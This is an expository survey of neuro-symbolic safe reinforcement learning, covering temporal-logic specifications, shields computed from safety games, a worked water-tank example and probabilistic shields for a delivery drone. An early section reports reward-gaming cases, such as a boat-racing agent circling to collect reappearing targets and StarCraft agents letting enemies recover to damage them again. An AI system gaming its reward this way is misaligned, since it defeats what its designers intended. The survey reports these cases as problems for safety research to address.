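# Neuro-symbolic safe reinforcement learning: combining logical rules with learned policies

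## Reinforcement learning, safety and rules written in logic

Neuro-symbolic safe reinforcement learning is a group of methods for controlling machines that learn by trial and error. A neural network learns the task, and rules written in formal logic limit what it may do. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) describes neural learning as scalable but without guarantees, and symbolic reasoning as providing guarantees but not scalable.

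The idea of shielding a learning agent came from control theory. In 1987 Peter Ramadge and Murray Wonham published a theory of supervisory control in which a high-level controller may disable certain actions of the controllers beneath it. Roderick Bloem and colleagues introduced the shield in 2015 as a component that corrects a running system when it is about to break a rule. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) then applied a shield to a learning agent.

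### How an agent learns, and how it comes to do harm

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent repeatedly observes the state of its environment and picks an action. After each action, the environment moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward. Researchers usually model this loop as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, and a reward for each transition. "Markov" means that those probabilities don't depend on anything earlier, so the state has to include everything about the past that still affects what happens next.

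The policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that the agent uses to pick an action in each state. Training adjusts the policy to maximize the expected return. The return is the sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀ is the reward at the first step, r₁ the reward at the next, and so on. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight.

This set-up contains no prohibitions. In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of the field's standard textbook, Sutton and Barto (2018) describe a robot that collects empty cans in an office. Its battery is either high or low. The robot can search for cans or wait for someone to bring one, and when the battery is low it can also recharge. Each can earns a reward of 1. If the battery runs flat, somebody has to rescue the robot, and the reward is −3. This penalty cancels the reward from three cans, and whether it deters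 the robot depends on the other numbers in the example.

Suppose that a search yields two cans on average and a wait yields one, that a search on a high battery leaves it low half the time, and that a search on a low battery strands the robot one time in ten. A robot that always searches then averages a reward of about 1.58 per step, against 1.33 for one that recharges whenever the battery is low. Always searching is optimal here, even though it strands the robot about once every twelve steps. Recharging would be better only if the penalty for stranding were above 6. A designer needs the probabilities to calculate that threshold, but people usually turn to reinforcement learning because they don't know them.

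Training is also dangerous because the agent has to try an action to find out what it does, so any penalty comes after the harm. Könighofer and colleagues add that even when exploration is over and the agent takes the best actions it knows, it isn't guaranteed to avoid unsafe ones. Too little training can also do damage. *Q-Learning Lab* (2026) uses a small grid world in which the designer has mistakenly given a positive reward for falling into a pit. With a reward of +5, the pit was still a bad choice, but an undertrained agent headed for it as a convenient shortcut. With a reward of +20, the pit was the optimal destination, and the learning algorithm found it in all ten runs. An observer who saw only the behaviour could not have told whether the agent was undertrained or the reward had made the pit optimal.

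Real cases of the second fault are common. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 anecdotes, many of which describe this fault or related ones. In 2016 Dario Amodei and colleagues trained an agent on the boat-racing game CoastRunners, using the game's own score as the reward. The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and circled there, catching fire and crashing into other boats. It scored on average 20 per cent more than human players without finishing the race. Agents in a StarCraft II benchmark from 2019, which earned reward for damaging enemies, let some enemies recover in order to damage them again. Dharna and colleagues argue that the problem persists in recent large models, which can make it worse.

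Better rewards help, but Sutton and Barto advise that a reward should express what the designer wants achieved, not how to achieve it. Most safety requirements concern how the agent achieves its goal, such as delivering a parcel without hitting anyone, so they need to be expressed in a different language.

### Rules about sequences of events

Most of this work uses linear temporal logic (LTL), which the computer scientist Amir Pnueli proposed in 1977 for checking programs. An LTL formula is true or false of a run, which is an endless sequence of moments, each with a list of the facts that hold at that moment. LTL adds four operators to the ordinary "not" (¬), "and" (∧) and "or" (∨): G for "always", F for "eventually", X for "next" and U for "until". Three formulas about a delivery robot use all four.

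- G(clear ∨ X stopped): at every moment, either the path ahead is clear or the robot is at a standstill one moment later.
- F delivered: now or at some later moment, the parcel is at its destination.
- (¬open) U key: the robot does not open the door until it has the key, and at some point it does have the key.

The stopping rule has the same form as an example from Alshiekh and colleagues. "X stopped" means that the robot has stopped at the next step, "or" allows two ways to comply, and G means that the rule applies at every position in the run. Operators can also be nested. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) gives a specification, a precise statement in formal logic of what a system must or must not do, for a robot in an office building. The robot must keep returning to each of two offices forever (G F office, "always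 eventually"), stay out of the conference room while a meeting is on, and go to the break room at least once.

These requirements differ in a way that matters for enforcement. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, treat a property as a set of runs. In a safety property, every run outside the set has a finite beginning that no continuation can bring back into the set, so the violation occurs at an identifiable moment. In a liveness property, every finite beginning has some continuation that lies in the set. The stopping rule is a safety property. "F delivered" is a liveness property, because the parcel may still arrive however long it has been in the depot. The key rule combines the two, since "no opening before the key" is a safety property and "the key turns up eventually" is a liveness property.

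Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For any property P, let S be the smallest safety property that contains P, and let L be all runs except those in S but outside P. The runs in both S and L are exactly those in P. L is a liveness property because every finite beginning has a continuation in L. If one had none, all its continuations would be in S but outside P, and removing them from S would leave a smaller safety property that still contains P, contradicting the choice of S.

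A monitor can detect the violation of a safety property as it happens, but no finite record can prove that a liveness property has failed. Adding a deadline turns a liveness property into a safety property. "Deliver within 30 minutes" is a safety property because a monitor can detect the failure once 30 minutes have passed. A safety rule may require very little of a robot, since one that never moves fully obeys the stopping rule.

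A program can translate any safety formula in LTL into an automaton, a machine with finitely many states that reads the run one moment at a time. The automaton for the stopping rule needs three states, and at each moment it moves as follows.

| Automaton is in | What holds at this moment | Automaton moves to |
|---|---|---|
| Free | path clear | Free |
| Free | path blocked | Must stop |
| Must stop | robot stopped, path clear | Free |
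| Must stop | robot stopped, path blocked | Must stop |
| Must stop | robot moving | Broken |
| Broken | anything | Broken |

Suppose a clear path becomes blocked and the robot stops, but then rolls forward before the path has cleared. The automaton moves from Free to Must stop, stays there while the robot stands still, and then enters Broken, which it never leaves. Checking the rule requires remembering only the automaton's current state. The designer can now combine the automaton with a model of the environment, which turns a rule about endless sequences into a requirement to avoid certain states, the starting point for computing a shield.

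Liveness properties require a different kind of automaton, because no single moment in a run determines whether they hold. A Büchi automaton accepts a run if it passes through a marked state infinitely often. For the example of the two offices, Manganaris and colleagues draw one with three states that returns to its marked state each time the robot has visited both. *Recognizing Safety and Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1986) shows how to tell from the structure of a Büchi automaton whether its property is safety or liveness, and how to split a mixed property into a safety part and a liveness part.

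### Changing the reward, limiting the cost, blocking the action

Könighofer and colleagues sort research on safe reinforcement learning into three categories. Designers can shape the reward so that safe behaviour earns a higher reward. They can add a second signal, called a cost, and put a limit on it. Or they can block unsafe actions while the agent runs.

Shaping the reward leaves the problem of the can-collecting robot in place, because enough reward can still outweigh any harm. The cost approach takes harm out of the reward and looks for the policy with the highest expected return among those whose expected total cost stays below a threshold d. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, point out that most work sets d above zero, for example at 25 in Safety Gymnasium, a common set of simulated tasks. A threshold above zero suits costs such as wear or battery use but is a poor fit for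 collisions, because the limit applies to an average. Without discounting, 99 runs with no cost and one run with a cost of 2,500 average 25. *Safe Score Matching* (2026) notes that even the optimal policy can meet the limit on average while individual runs break the safety condition.

It is also hard to make a learning algorithm respect the limit. One way is to subtract a penalty for exceeding it. With a smooth penalty, according to *CSPO* (2026), the solution typically matches that of the constrained problem only as the penalty's weight goes to infinity, and large weights make training erratic and the policy too cautious. Wagner and colleagues report a similar problem for algorithms that adjust the weight during training: small penalties tend to give unsafe policies, and large ones tend to give policies that hardly do the task. Their own method sets the permitted cost to zero. Each update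 must achieve a fixed fraction of the largest available reduction in cost, and is otherwise free to raise the reward. They prove that an idealised version reaches zero cost in finite MDPs where a zero-cost policy exists. For the version that runs on real networks, the proof covers only small local improvements, and they assume that training accidents happen in a simulator.

A shield, computed from a specification and a model, blocks or replaces unsafe actions while the agent runs. A pre-shield offers the agent only safe actions, while a post-shield corrects the agent's choice if it is unsafe. Both work from the first step of training, when the policy is at its worst.

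Shielding gives up some reward and requires a good deal of prior knowledge. *ProSh* (2025) constructs a tiny MDP with a cost limit of 0.5, where the best policy chooses between two actions with equal probability and earns an expected reward of 0.5. A classic shield would forbid the costly action outright, which rules out that policy. This is wasteful if the cost represents battery wear, but if it represents a collision, the shield is meant to prevent that random choice. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) notes that shields give hard safety in theory but often rely on a model of the dynamics, a safe set fixed beforehand or an outside supervisor.

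### Where the logic can enter

Besides filtering actions, engineers can apply a symbolic rule in several other ways. They can prove a theorem about the controller before it runs, for example in differential dynamic logic, a logic for programs that steer continuously moving systems. They can make part of the policy a short program that a person or a proof tool can read. They can also build the rule into the neural network as a layer or translate it into rewards. Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, distinguish encouraging compliance from enforcing it. Rewards encourage compliance, while filters enforce it. A layer in the network may do either, depending on whether its structure rules out forbidden actions or training makes them unlikely.

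Oswald, Deuser and Bräunl (2026), in *Managing Action Preconditions in Neuro-Symbolic RL*, tested the difference by putting the same rules in three places. The rules were preconditions, such as having free hands before picking something up. The task was to fetch a ball in a maze with a hidden key and a locked door.

| Where the rules entered | Success in the maze | Can the agent break a rule? |
|---|---|---|
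| Nowhere | 88.8% (± 6.1) | yes |
| Filter after training only | 90.0% (± 8.4) | no |
| Filter during training and use | 98.2% (± 0.3) | no |
| Learned by part of the network | 93.8% (± 7.3) | yes |

The gain from filtering only after training could be chance, given the spread between runs. Filtering during training did much better, partly because the filter also carried out a permitted action automatically as soon as its preconditions held, so the policy only had to learn where to go. On a robot-arm task that ordinary training already solved about 97 per cent of the time, neither the filter in training nor the learned rule raised the success rate, but both reached it about twice as fast. The last column is more important here because a network that has only learned the rule can still select an action whose preconditions do not hold, even if it rarely does.

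### Verifiability and flexibility

One of the main criteria for comparing such different methods is verifiability, which covers what has been proved, about which part of the system, and under what assumptions. A proof about a shield doesn't extend to the network behind it, which may keep proposing actions that would cause collisions even if the shield blocks them all. The property to look for is soundness, which means that everything the method allows satisfies the specification, given the method's model.

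Every guarantee in this field is relative to a model. Shields typically work from an abstraction, a simplified model of the environment that keeps only what matters for the specification. Alshiekh and colleagues require the abstraction to be conservative, so that it covers everything the real environment might do. Könighofer and colleagues warn that if the model wrongly marks a state as harmless, the shield will not keep the agent out of it. A shield also cannot make a camera recognise an obstacle. The link from raw input to the symbols in a rule, called grounding, can fail even when a system gives all the right answers in training. Marra and colleagues describe a driving system that has to stop for red lights and for pedestrians, and learns to register pedestrians as red lights. The mistake goes unnoticed because the car stops either way, but if the same perception is used in an ambulance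 that may cross on red, the ambulance may not stop for pedestrians.

Flexibility includes both permissiveness, which is how much of the agent's safe behaviour a method leaves untouched, and how easily the rule can be changed. These do not always go together. A shield that allowed a car only to brake would be safe on most roads but useless, so Alshiekh and colleagues ask for minimum interference, which means forbidding an action only if it could endanger safety. An engineer can replace an external filter without changing the network, whereas changing a rule stored in the network's weights requires retraining.

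The hardest part of shielding is handling an environment that nobody has fully described, since a shield needs a model before the agent has learned anything. However, the model can be much coarser than the environment. Alshiekh and colleagues allow a finite abstraction of an MDP, even one that has infinitely many states or that the designer knows only roughly. Könighofer and colleagues shrink the model by leaving out whatever doesn't affect safety. For example, a model used to prevent collisions must include where a drone can drift, but it can omit the address on the drone's parcel.

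## Computing a shield from a temporal-logic rule for a water tank

Alshiekh and colleagues explain their method on a hot-water tank, an example small enough to work through by hand. A heater keeps the water warm, and its energy use depends on how full the tank is, in a way the designer doesn't know. The agent must learn by trial and error which levels use little energy, and it controls only a valve on the inflow pipe.

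The tank holds 100 litres. Between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second while the valve is open, and none while it is closed. Between 0 and 1 litre flows out each second. The tank must never overflow or run dry. To limit wear, the valve must stay open or closed for at least three seconds before it switches again.

### The rule and the model

The specification joins four LTL formulas with "and". The arrow stands for "if … then".

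- G(level > 0): the tank never runs dry.
- G(level < 100): it never overflows.
- G((open ∧ X closed) → (XX closed ∧ XXX closed)): if the valve is open now and closed at the next moment, it stays closed for the two moments after that.
- G((closed ∧ X open) → (XX open ∧ XXX open)): the same for opening.

All four are safety properties, so a program can translate them into an automaton. To check the two valve rules, the automaton has to track the current setting and how many more seconds the valve must keep it (two, one or zero). That takes six states, plus one for a broken rule.

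The abstraction models only how much the water level can change in a second. It omits the heater and the energy bill because they don't affect whether the tank overflows. In whole litres, the level rises by 0, 1 or 2 each second while the valve is open and falls by 0 or 1 while it is closed. The abstraction lists these possible changes without assigning them probabilities.

The next step is to combine the two automata into a product with 602 states. Of these, 600 pair one of six valve situations with one of a hundred water levels, for example "open, one more second to go, 98 litres". Another is an error state for a broken rule. The last, which Alshiekh and colleagues call a paradise state, covers water behaviour that the abstraction excludes, such as a rise of 5 litres in a second.

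### Working backwards from a violation

The product defines a two-player game. The system sets the valve, and the environment then picks any change in water level that the abstraction permits. The system wins if play never reaches the error state. It also wins if play reaches the paradise state, because a shield only has to work in environments that match its abstraction.

A state is dangerous if the environment can force a violation from it whatever the system does. A 2025 review by Könighofer and colleagues describes how to find all such states. The algorithm starts with the states in which a rule is already broken. It then adds every state in which each available action could lead to a state already in the set, and repeats this step until there are no more states to add. The remaining states form the winning region. The running time is linear in the size of the game.

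For the tank, two rounds are enough.

| Round | Valve | Seconds it must still stay that way | Litres | Why the state is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | open | 1 or 2 | 98 or 99 | the next second may bring 2 litres |
| 1 | closed | 1 or 2 | 1 | the next second may drain the last litre |
| 2 | open | 2 | 96 or 97 | the level may reach 98 or 99 with a second to go |
| 2 | closed | 2 | 2 | the level may reach 1 with a second to go |

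That makes nine dangerous combinations, which fits the remark by Alshiekh and colleagues that most states are winning and a few are not.

The shield forbids opening the valve above 93 litres. Opening it at 94 could lead to 96 litres with two seconds to go, which is a dangerous state. At 93, the worst case is 95, then 97, then 99, and the valve can close just in time. The shield also forbids closing the valve below 4 litres. Closing it at 3 could lead to 2 litres with two seconds to go, which is also dangerous. At 4, the worst case is 3, then 2, then 1, and then the valve can open again, after which the inflow at least matches the outflow. A valve that has already been closed for three seconds may stay closed until the level is down to 1 litre.

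A filter that checked only one second ahead would fail here. It would let the valve open at 97 litres, since the level can't pass 99 in the next second. After that, one rule would require the valve to stay open and another would require it to close.

The same computation shows when no shield exists. Suppose the tank had a capacity of only 7 litres. Three seconds of inflow can add 6 litres, and the tank always contains at least 1, so a closed valve could never safely open again. The valve can't stay closed forever because the tank would run dry, and leaving it open forever could cause a flood. Könighofer and colleagues say the practical course in such cases is to lower the requirements if possible, though here a designer could also use a larger tank.

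### Before or after the agent's choice

A pre-shield gives the agent the list of actions that keep the game inside the winning region whatever the environment does next. At 95 litres with the valve closed, the list contains only "closed". The learning algorithm must accept such a list. According to Könighofer and colleagues, several common algorithms have versions that do, including deep Q-learning, which trains a network to estimate the value of each action, and proximal policy optimization (PPO), which adjusts the policy directly.

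A post-shield, which acts after the agent has chosen, works with any learning algorithm and even with a finished policy that can't be retrained. When several replacements are safe, Alshiekh and colleagues suggest that the agent rank its actions. The shield then carries out the highest-ranked safe action, and chooses one itself only if every ranked action is unsafe.

If the agent proposes "open" and the shield substitutes "closed", the reward that follows belongs to "closed", but the learning algorithm also needs a value for "open". Alshiekh and colleagues consider two options. One is to penalize the proposal, so that the agent learns to avoid it without ever flooding the tank. The other is to give the proposal the same reward as "closed". The agent then has no reason to stop proposing "open", which does no harm as long as the shield keeps replacing it. They say the shield has to stay on after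 training under either option, since even penalties don't guarantee that the final policy is free of unsafe actions.

*Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022) measured how much agents come to depend on a shield. The agents played a two-player version of the computer game Snake, in which a player can win by making the other snake crash. After training, each agent played 1,000 games with a shield and 1,000 without. Some agents had received a 100-point penalty for every action the shield blocked.

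| Training | Wins without a shield | Wins with a shield |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Strict shield, no penalties | 698 | 906 |
| Strict shield, penalties | 776 | 919 |
| Lenient shield, penalties | 741 | 925 |

Penalties helped, but when tested without a shield, every agent trained with one played worse than the agent trained without one. Könighofer and colleagues suggest that the penalty may come too early to be informative, because it follows a move that could lead to a crash, not the crash itself. With a shield, the four agents played nearly equally well. An engineer therefore can't use a shield to make training safe and then remove it.

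### Correctness, minimal interference and convergence

The shield is correct because of how the algorithm constructs the winning region, where the game starts. Every state in that region has at least one action that keeps the game inside it, whatever the environment does. The shield allows only such actions, so there is always an allowed action and the game never leaves the region. The specification can fail only after the real environment does something that the abstraction rules out.

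The second proof shows that the shield's interference is minimal. Suppose the shield blocks "open" at 94 litres. Alshiekh and colleagues construct a second environment that also fits the abstraction and everything observed so far, but in which every change of level the abstraction permits has a positive probability. Opening the valve in that environment could therefore lead to a violation, however well the agent acts afterwards. The shield cannot rule out this environment, so it has to block the action. The interference is minimal only relative to the abstraction. If the real inflow never exceeded 1.5 litres per second, opening the valve at 95 litres would be safe, but a shield computed for 2 litres per second would still forbid it.

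The third result is that any learning algorithm that converges to an optimal policy in ordinary MDPs also converges with a shield, to the best policy the shield permits, because an MDP combined with a shield is again an MDP. The agent must observe the state of the shield as well as that of the environment, because the best action at 50 litres may depend on how long the valve must stay open. The way the shield picks replacement actions must also stay the same over time. Algorithms that use deep networks mostly have no such convergence guarantee to begin with, so the result gives little assurance about their reward, though the safety proof still holds.

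### Tests from 2017 to 2026

Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields on five tasks, using an ordinary desktop computer.

| Task | What the shield enforced | Time to compute it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot in a 9 × 9 grid | no crashes, no more than two steps in a row on a bomb | 2 s | no violations, faster learning |
| Robot in a 15 × 9 grid with a moving opponent | no crashes | 0.6 s | no violations; best path found in one setting only |
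| Car driving around a block | no contact with walls | 2 s | no crashes, faster learning |
| Seaquest, an Atari submarine game | surface before the oxygen runs out; with oxygen left, don't surface without a diver | not stated | no violations, score unchanged |
| Water tank | the four formulas above | under 1 s | same final policy, reached much sooner |

In the small grid, the shielded robot reached the top reward, but an unshielded robot with large penalties for unsafe actions never did. In the larger grid, only the robot that ranked three actions and received no penalties for corrections found the best path. The unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training.

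These were favourable conditions. Both grid shields used an exact model of the grid. In Seaquest, the agent received only the screen image, but the shield read the depth, oxygen level and number of divers from the simulator's internal state. The result does not show whether a shield could work from the image alone.

Könighofer and colleagues give a newer demonstration in their review. A drone has to deliver packages in a grid of buildings where a second drone is flying. The model treats the second drone as an opponent that is trying to collide, so the guarantee holds however that drone behaves. Over five training runs, the shielded agent never collided. It also learned the task in a fraction of the time the unshielded agent needed, because the shield handled the hard part, which was avoiding the other drone. The unshielded agent eventually reached a similar reward, after many collisions.

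Despite such results, few researchers in reinforcement learning have used shields. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Pranger and Könighofer (2026) attribute this mainly to software. Tempest, their group's program for computing shields, ran from the command line, while most people in the field work in Python and don't know the language used to write Tempest's models. Their new library, TempestPy, connects Tempest to Gymnasium, a standard Python interface for training environments. MiniGridSafe, a companion set of grid worlds, writes the model automatically.

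In one of these worlds, the agent has to reach a goal without being caught by a patrolling adversary. The shielded agent quickly learned to do this, while the unshielded agent never learned to avoid the adversary and its reward stayed low. Outside MiniGridSafe, users still have to write the model and a function that maps each observation to a model state. TempestPy also has to list every state individually, which limits it to small environments.

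### When the model is too large

The tank's shield is easy to compute because the tank has one level and one valve. Ten such tanks sharing a pump would have about 6 × 10²⁷ combined states, too many even for an algorithm whose running time is linear in the number of states. Könighofer and colleagues write that the best current methods handle billions of states and that real applications may need far more.

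The usual remedy is a smaller model. The driving task in the 2017 paper takes place in an area of 480 × 480 pixels, and the car can head in any direction. The shield's only input is which walls are less than 60 pixels away. This works because the shield can keep the car away from every wall without using its exact position. However, a coarse model makes the shield stricter, which may keep the agent from reaching the best policy.

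Another remedy is to compute the shield while the agent is running, only for situations that are about to arise. In the Snake experiments, a snake decides only at crossings. When it enters a corridor, the program starts analysing the next crossing for every position the opponent might have reached by then, and updates the result whenever the opponent commits to a corridor. In 200 measurements, looking up to 17 steps ahead never took more than a second, and looking 20 steps ahead took about 3 seconds at worst. Könighofer and colleagues cite an earlier shield for a similar game that looked 10 steps ahead and took about 6 hours to compute in advance.

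In a simpler version of the experiment, an agent trained with this online shield won 96 of 100 games, while one trained without it won 54. The shielded agent lost no training games through collisions. But the method gives a weaker guarantee than the tank's shield. It covers only a limited number of steps, so the snake may reach a position where every continuation is risky. It also relies on probabilities for the opponent's moves and allows some risk. The computation has no fixed time limit, so the method suits only agents that can wait, which may include a snake at a crossing or a robot in a warehouse but not a car on a motorway.

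Sometimes the rule changes during use, as when a robot discovers obstacles. Corsi, Mallik and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications*, divide the robot's field of view into at least 400 cells, any of which may be blocked. Computing a shield for each possible arrangement would require at least 2⁴⁰⁰ shields, so they compute one per cell beforehand, which took between 3 and 19 minutes in total, depending on the grid's resolution. When the robot sees obstacles, the program allows only the actions that all the relevant shields permit. It then removes any action that could lead to a state with no permitted action left, because two shields may each permit an action in that state but not the same one.

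The simulated robot never hit anything, and combining shields was up to five times faster than computing a new one. Combining them still took up to a few seconds per step, while the robot model advances in steps of a tenth of a second. To be safe, the shield has to treat everything beyond the robot's sensor range as an obstacle, and the robot sometimes got stuck.

### When the environment breaks the assumptions

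If a burst pipe added 5 litres to the tank in one second, the game would move to the paradise state. The shield would count as having won and would guarantee nothing from then on.

*Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) deals with such cases by repairing the specification at run time. The specification is in GR(1) ("generalized reactivity of rank 1"), a part of LTL whose formulas consist of assumptions about the environment and guarantees the system must meet if those assumptions hold. Both can include starting conditions, rules for single steps and events that must keep recurring. Computing a shield from a GR(1) formula takes polynomial time, whereas for full LTL the time is doubly exponential in the formula's length. For repair, the main advantage is that the formula contains the assumptions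 explicitly, so a program can check and change them.

The first test case is a pump in a mine. The pump must run when the water is high, and it must be off when there is methane, because running it could cause an explosion. The original specification assumes that high water and methane never occur together. If they do, no action obeys both rules.

A monitor checks the assumptions at every step. When one fails, the agent pauses, and a program that learns logical rules from examples weakens the assumption just enough to allow what has happened. A second program checks whether the system can still keep all its guarantees. If it can't, the second program produces a strategy the environment could use to force a violation, and the first program uses that strategy to weaken the guarantees until a shield exists again. In the mine, the repaired rule is to pump when the water is high and there is no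 methane.

Georgescu and colleagues trained agents in a mine where the assumption held and then tested them in one where it sometimes failed. The results are averages over ten training runs, and rewards are negative because they consist of penalties.

| Controller | Reward in the test | Share of test runs that kept the repaired rules |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Q-learning without a shield | −672 | 0% |
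| Deep Q-learning with a fixed shield for both rules | −747 | 0% |
| Deep Q-learning with a self-repairing shield | −765 | 100% |
| Controller computed from the repaired rules, no learning | −1,018 | 100% |
| Constrained policy optimization (CPO) | −780 | 1% |
| PPO with an adjustable penalty | −691 | 1% |

The last two rows are cost-limit methods. Both followed the rules throughout training but broke them once the environment changed. The controller without learning was safe but expensive, because it couldn't take advantage of cheap electricity.

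The second test case is Seaquest, with the emulator altered so that oxygen runs out twice as fast once it has fallen to 48 of 64 units. With a fixed shield, the submarine ran out of oxygen in essentially every test game. With the self-repairing shield it never did, and it scored 59 points on average. A shield computed in advance for the faster rate scored 76, and the two cost-limit methods stayed safe but scored only about 20. In one logged repair, the program dropped the goals of rescuing divers at two of the four depths and kept the rule about oxygen.

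The repair comes with a proof that the new assumptions allow what has just happened and that some strategy fulfils the new guarantees, but the proof doesn't show that those guarantees are good enough. In the mine, either rule could have been weakened, and the flooding rule was weakened because Georgescu and colleagues judged an explosion to be worse. In Seaquest, the faster rate began while the submarine still had three quarters of its oxygen. If it had begun when the submarine could no longer reach the surface, no repair could have preserved the oxygen rule.

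The monitor also can't detect violations of some assumptions. When Georgescu and colleagues added the requirement that high water must always eventually go down, they had to assume that methane keeps clearing for two steps at a time, since otherwise the pump might never run. That is a liveness assumption, so the monitor can only warn that the methane has lasted a long time. The shield keeps goals like lowering the water achievable but doesn't make the agent pursue them. Repairs can be slow for large specifications, and the agent's pause is harmless in a simulator but could be dangerous in a mine that is filling with water.

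## Shields that allow a delivery drone a small risk

The water tank's shield guards against every change of level that its model permits, however unlikely. That is too strict for a drone delivering parcels among tall buildings in gusty wind. If the shield treats gusts as an opponent's moves, as in the tank's safety game, a few gusts in a row can push the drone into a wall from almost anywhere in the street. No action is then free of risk, so the shield can't permit the flight, even if only one delivery in ten thousand would end in a crash. A probabilistic shield accounts for how likely the gusts are and allows actions whose risk stays below a limit.

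### Calculating the risk of an action

Könighofer and colleagues define a shield that allows a small risk in their 2025 review. The designer chooses a threshold ε and a horizon of h steps. An action is safe if the probability of reaching a bad state within h steps is at most ε when the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards.

The horizon has to be finite because an event with even a tiny probability at each step will almost certainly happen eventually. Over unlimited time, a probabilistic shield would be nearly as strict as the tank's. The horizon might be the length of the mission, the expected battery life or the time an emergency procedure takes.

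Let x(s, h) be the lowest achievable probability of disaster within h steps from state s. Three rules determine it:

- x(s, h) = 1 if s is a bad state.
- x(s, 0) = 0 for every other state.
- Otherwise, x(s, h) = minₐ Σ P(s′ | s, a) · x(s′, h − 1), where the sum runs over the possible next states s′ and the minimum over the actions a.

The sum for an action is its risk. A program computes all the values for one step, uses them to compute the values for two steps, and so on. The running time is linear in the number of states, the number of actions and the horizon.

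Suppose the drone is flying north with a wall to its east. It can go only north or east, so north is always safer. At each step, the wind has a 5 per cent chance of also pushing it one cell east. The lowest achievable crash probabilities are as follows.

| Free cells between drone and wall | Within 1 step | Within 2 steps | Within 3 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 9.75% | 14.3% |
| 1 | 0% | 0.25% | 0.73% |
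| 2 | 0% | 0% | 0.01% |

With a horizon of three steps and a threshold of 1 per cent, the drone may fly north as long as at least one free cell separates it from the wall. If a gust pushes it into the cell next to the wall, no action meets the threshold. The shield then needs a fallback, such as landing or allowing only the safest action.

Könighofer and colleagues tested these shields on a simulated drone that had to deliver a package without hitting a building. The wind direction varied from cell to cell, and at each step the wind had a 5 per cent chance of displacing the drone. The horizon was 20 steps. Without a shield, the agent learned the shortest route, a narrow path close to the buildings. With the shield's threshold set to 3 or 5 per cent, it still flew between the buildings but kept slightly further from the walls. With the threshold set to 0, it flew all the way around them.

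Lower thresholds led to fewer crashes in training. The two agents that were allowed some risk learned faster and earned more reward than both the unshielded agent and the agent allowed no risk. The test used a single small map with known wind probabilities, but it shows why a designer might accept a small risk.

### Comparing each action with the safest one

A fixed threshold can leave the agent with no permitted action, as in the cell next to the wall. An earlier design, the δ-shield, avoids this. Nils Jansen and colleagues introduced it in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018), and a version of the paper appeared at a conference in 2020. A δ-shield compares each action with the safest one available and allows it if

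δ · (risk of the action) ≤ (risk of the safest action).

The designer picks δ between 0 and 1. With δ = 0, the shield allows every action. With δ = 0.5, it allows actions up to twice as risky as the safest one, and with δ = 1, it allows only the safest actions. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2020) point out in *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems* that at least one action always passes this test. They used the same rule for their shield in the game Snake.

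Jansen and colleagues tested δ-shields in the arcade game PAC-MAN, where ghosts chase the player through a maze, and in a warehouse with several corridors. They used Storm, a program that calculates probabilities in MDPs, to find the risk of each move. Even a model with only the safety-relevant details was very large, so they computed the shield in independent pieces. With four opponents, they calculated the risks for one opponent beforehand and combined the results for all four during the game.

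The relative rule also has drawbacks. If the safest action has no risk, any δ above 0 rules out every action with some risk, and the shield is as strict as the tank's. If the safest action has a 30 per cent risk, a δ of 0.5 permits actions with a risk of up to 60 per cent.

### How permitted risks add up

A shield that checks each action separately may also allow too much risk in total. The 2025 review gives an example with four decisions in a row. At each one, the agent can take action A, which is harmless, or action B, which leads to disaster with probability 0.1. The total probability of disaster must not exceed 0.1, so an agent that doesn't randomize can take B at most once.

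At the second decision, a shield that follows the definition above allows B, because the agent could take A from then on and the risk from that point would be exactly 0.1. The same reasoning applies at every decision, so the shield allows B all four times. If the agent takes B each time, the probability of disaster is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 0.34.

The shield could instead allow B only if the agent has not taken it before. This keeps the total risk within the limit, but Könighofer and colleagues object that such rules are hard to compute and tend to be too cautious. Such rules also penalize the agent for risks it has already survived. Forbidding B altogether works here but would leave no permitted action in many other models. The review accepts the first shield despite its weakness. That shield's threshold limits the risk the agent faces from each decision onwards if it acts safely afterwards,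 but does little to limit the risk of the whole flight.

### Why no shield can be both safe and fully permissive

The tank's shield keeps every policy safe and does not change policies that are already safe. In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) proved that for any risk limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is an MDP for which no shield has both properties.

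Their example has two branches. For the drone, these could be two streets, with a gust blowing it into the left or the right one with equal probability. Each street has a safe route and a fatal one, and the limit on the probability of a crash is 0.5. A policy that takes the fatal route in only one street crashes half the time, which is within the limit, but taking it in both means the drone always crashes.

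If a policy takes the fatal route in both streets, a safe shield must change the policy in at least one of them. Suppose the shield blocks the fatal route in the left street. Then it also blocks that route for a policy that takes it but would have flown safely in the right street, because the two policies behave identically up to that point. This second policy was within the limit, so the shield is not fully permissive. The same argument applies to the right street.

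Heck and colleagues extend the result to other limits by embedding the two streets in a larger example. For a limit of 0.1, for example, the drone could crash at once with probability 0.05, reach the two streets with probability 0.1, and otherwise arrive safely. Its total crash risk is then at most 0.1 exactly when its risk in the streets, once it reaches them, is at most 0.5.

The probability of a crash depends on what the drone would do in both streets, but the shield sees what the drone does in only one. More computing power wouldn't help. The proof applies even to a shield that remembers everything that has happened and uses exact probabilities, provided it can't inspect the policy to find out what the drone would do elsewhere.

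### Optimistic, pessimistic and saturated shields

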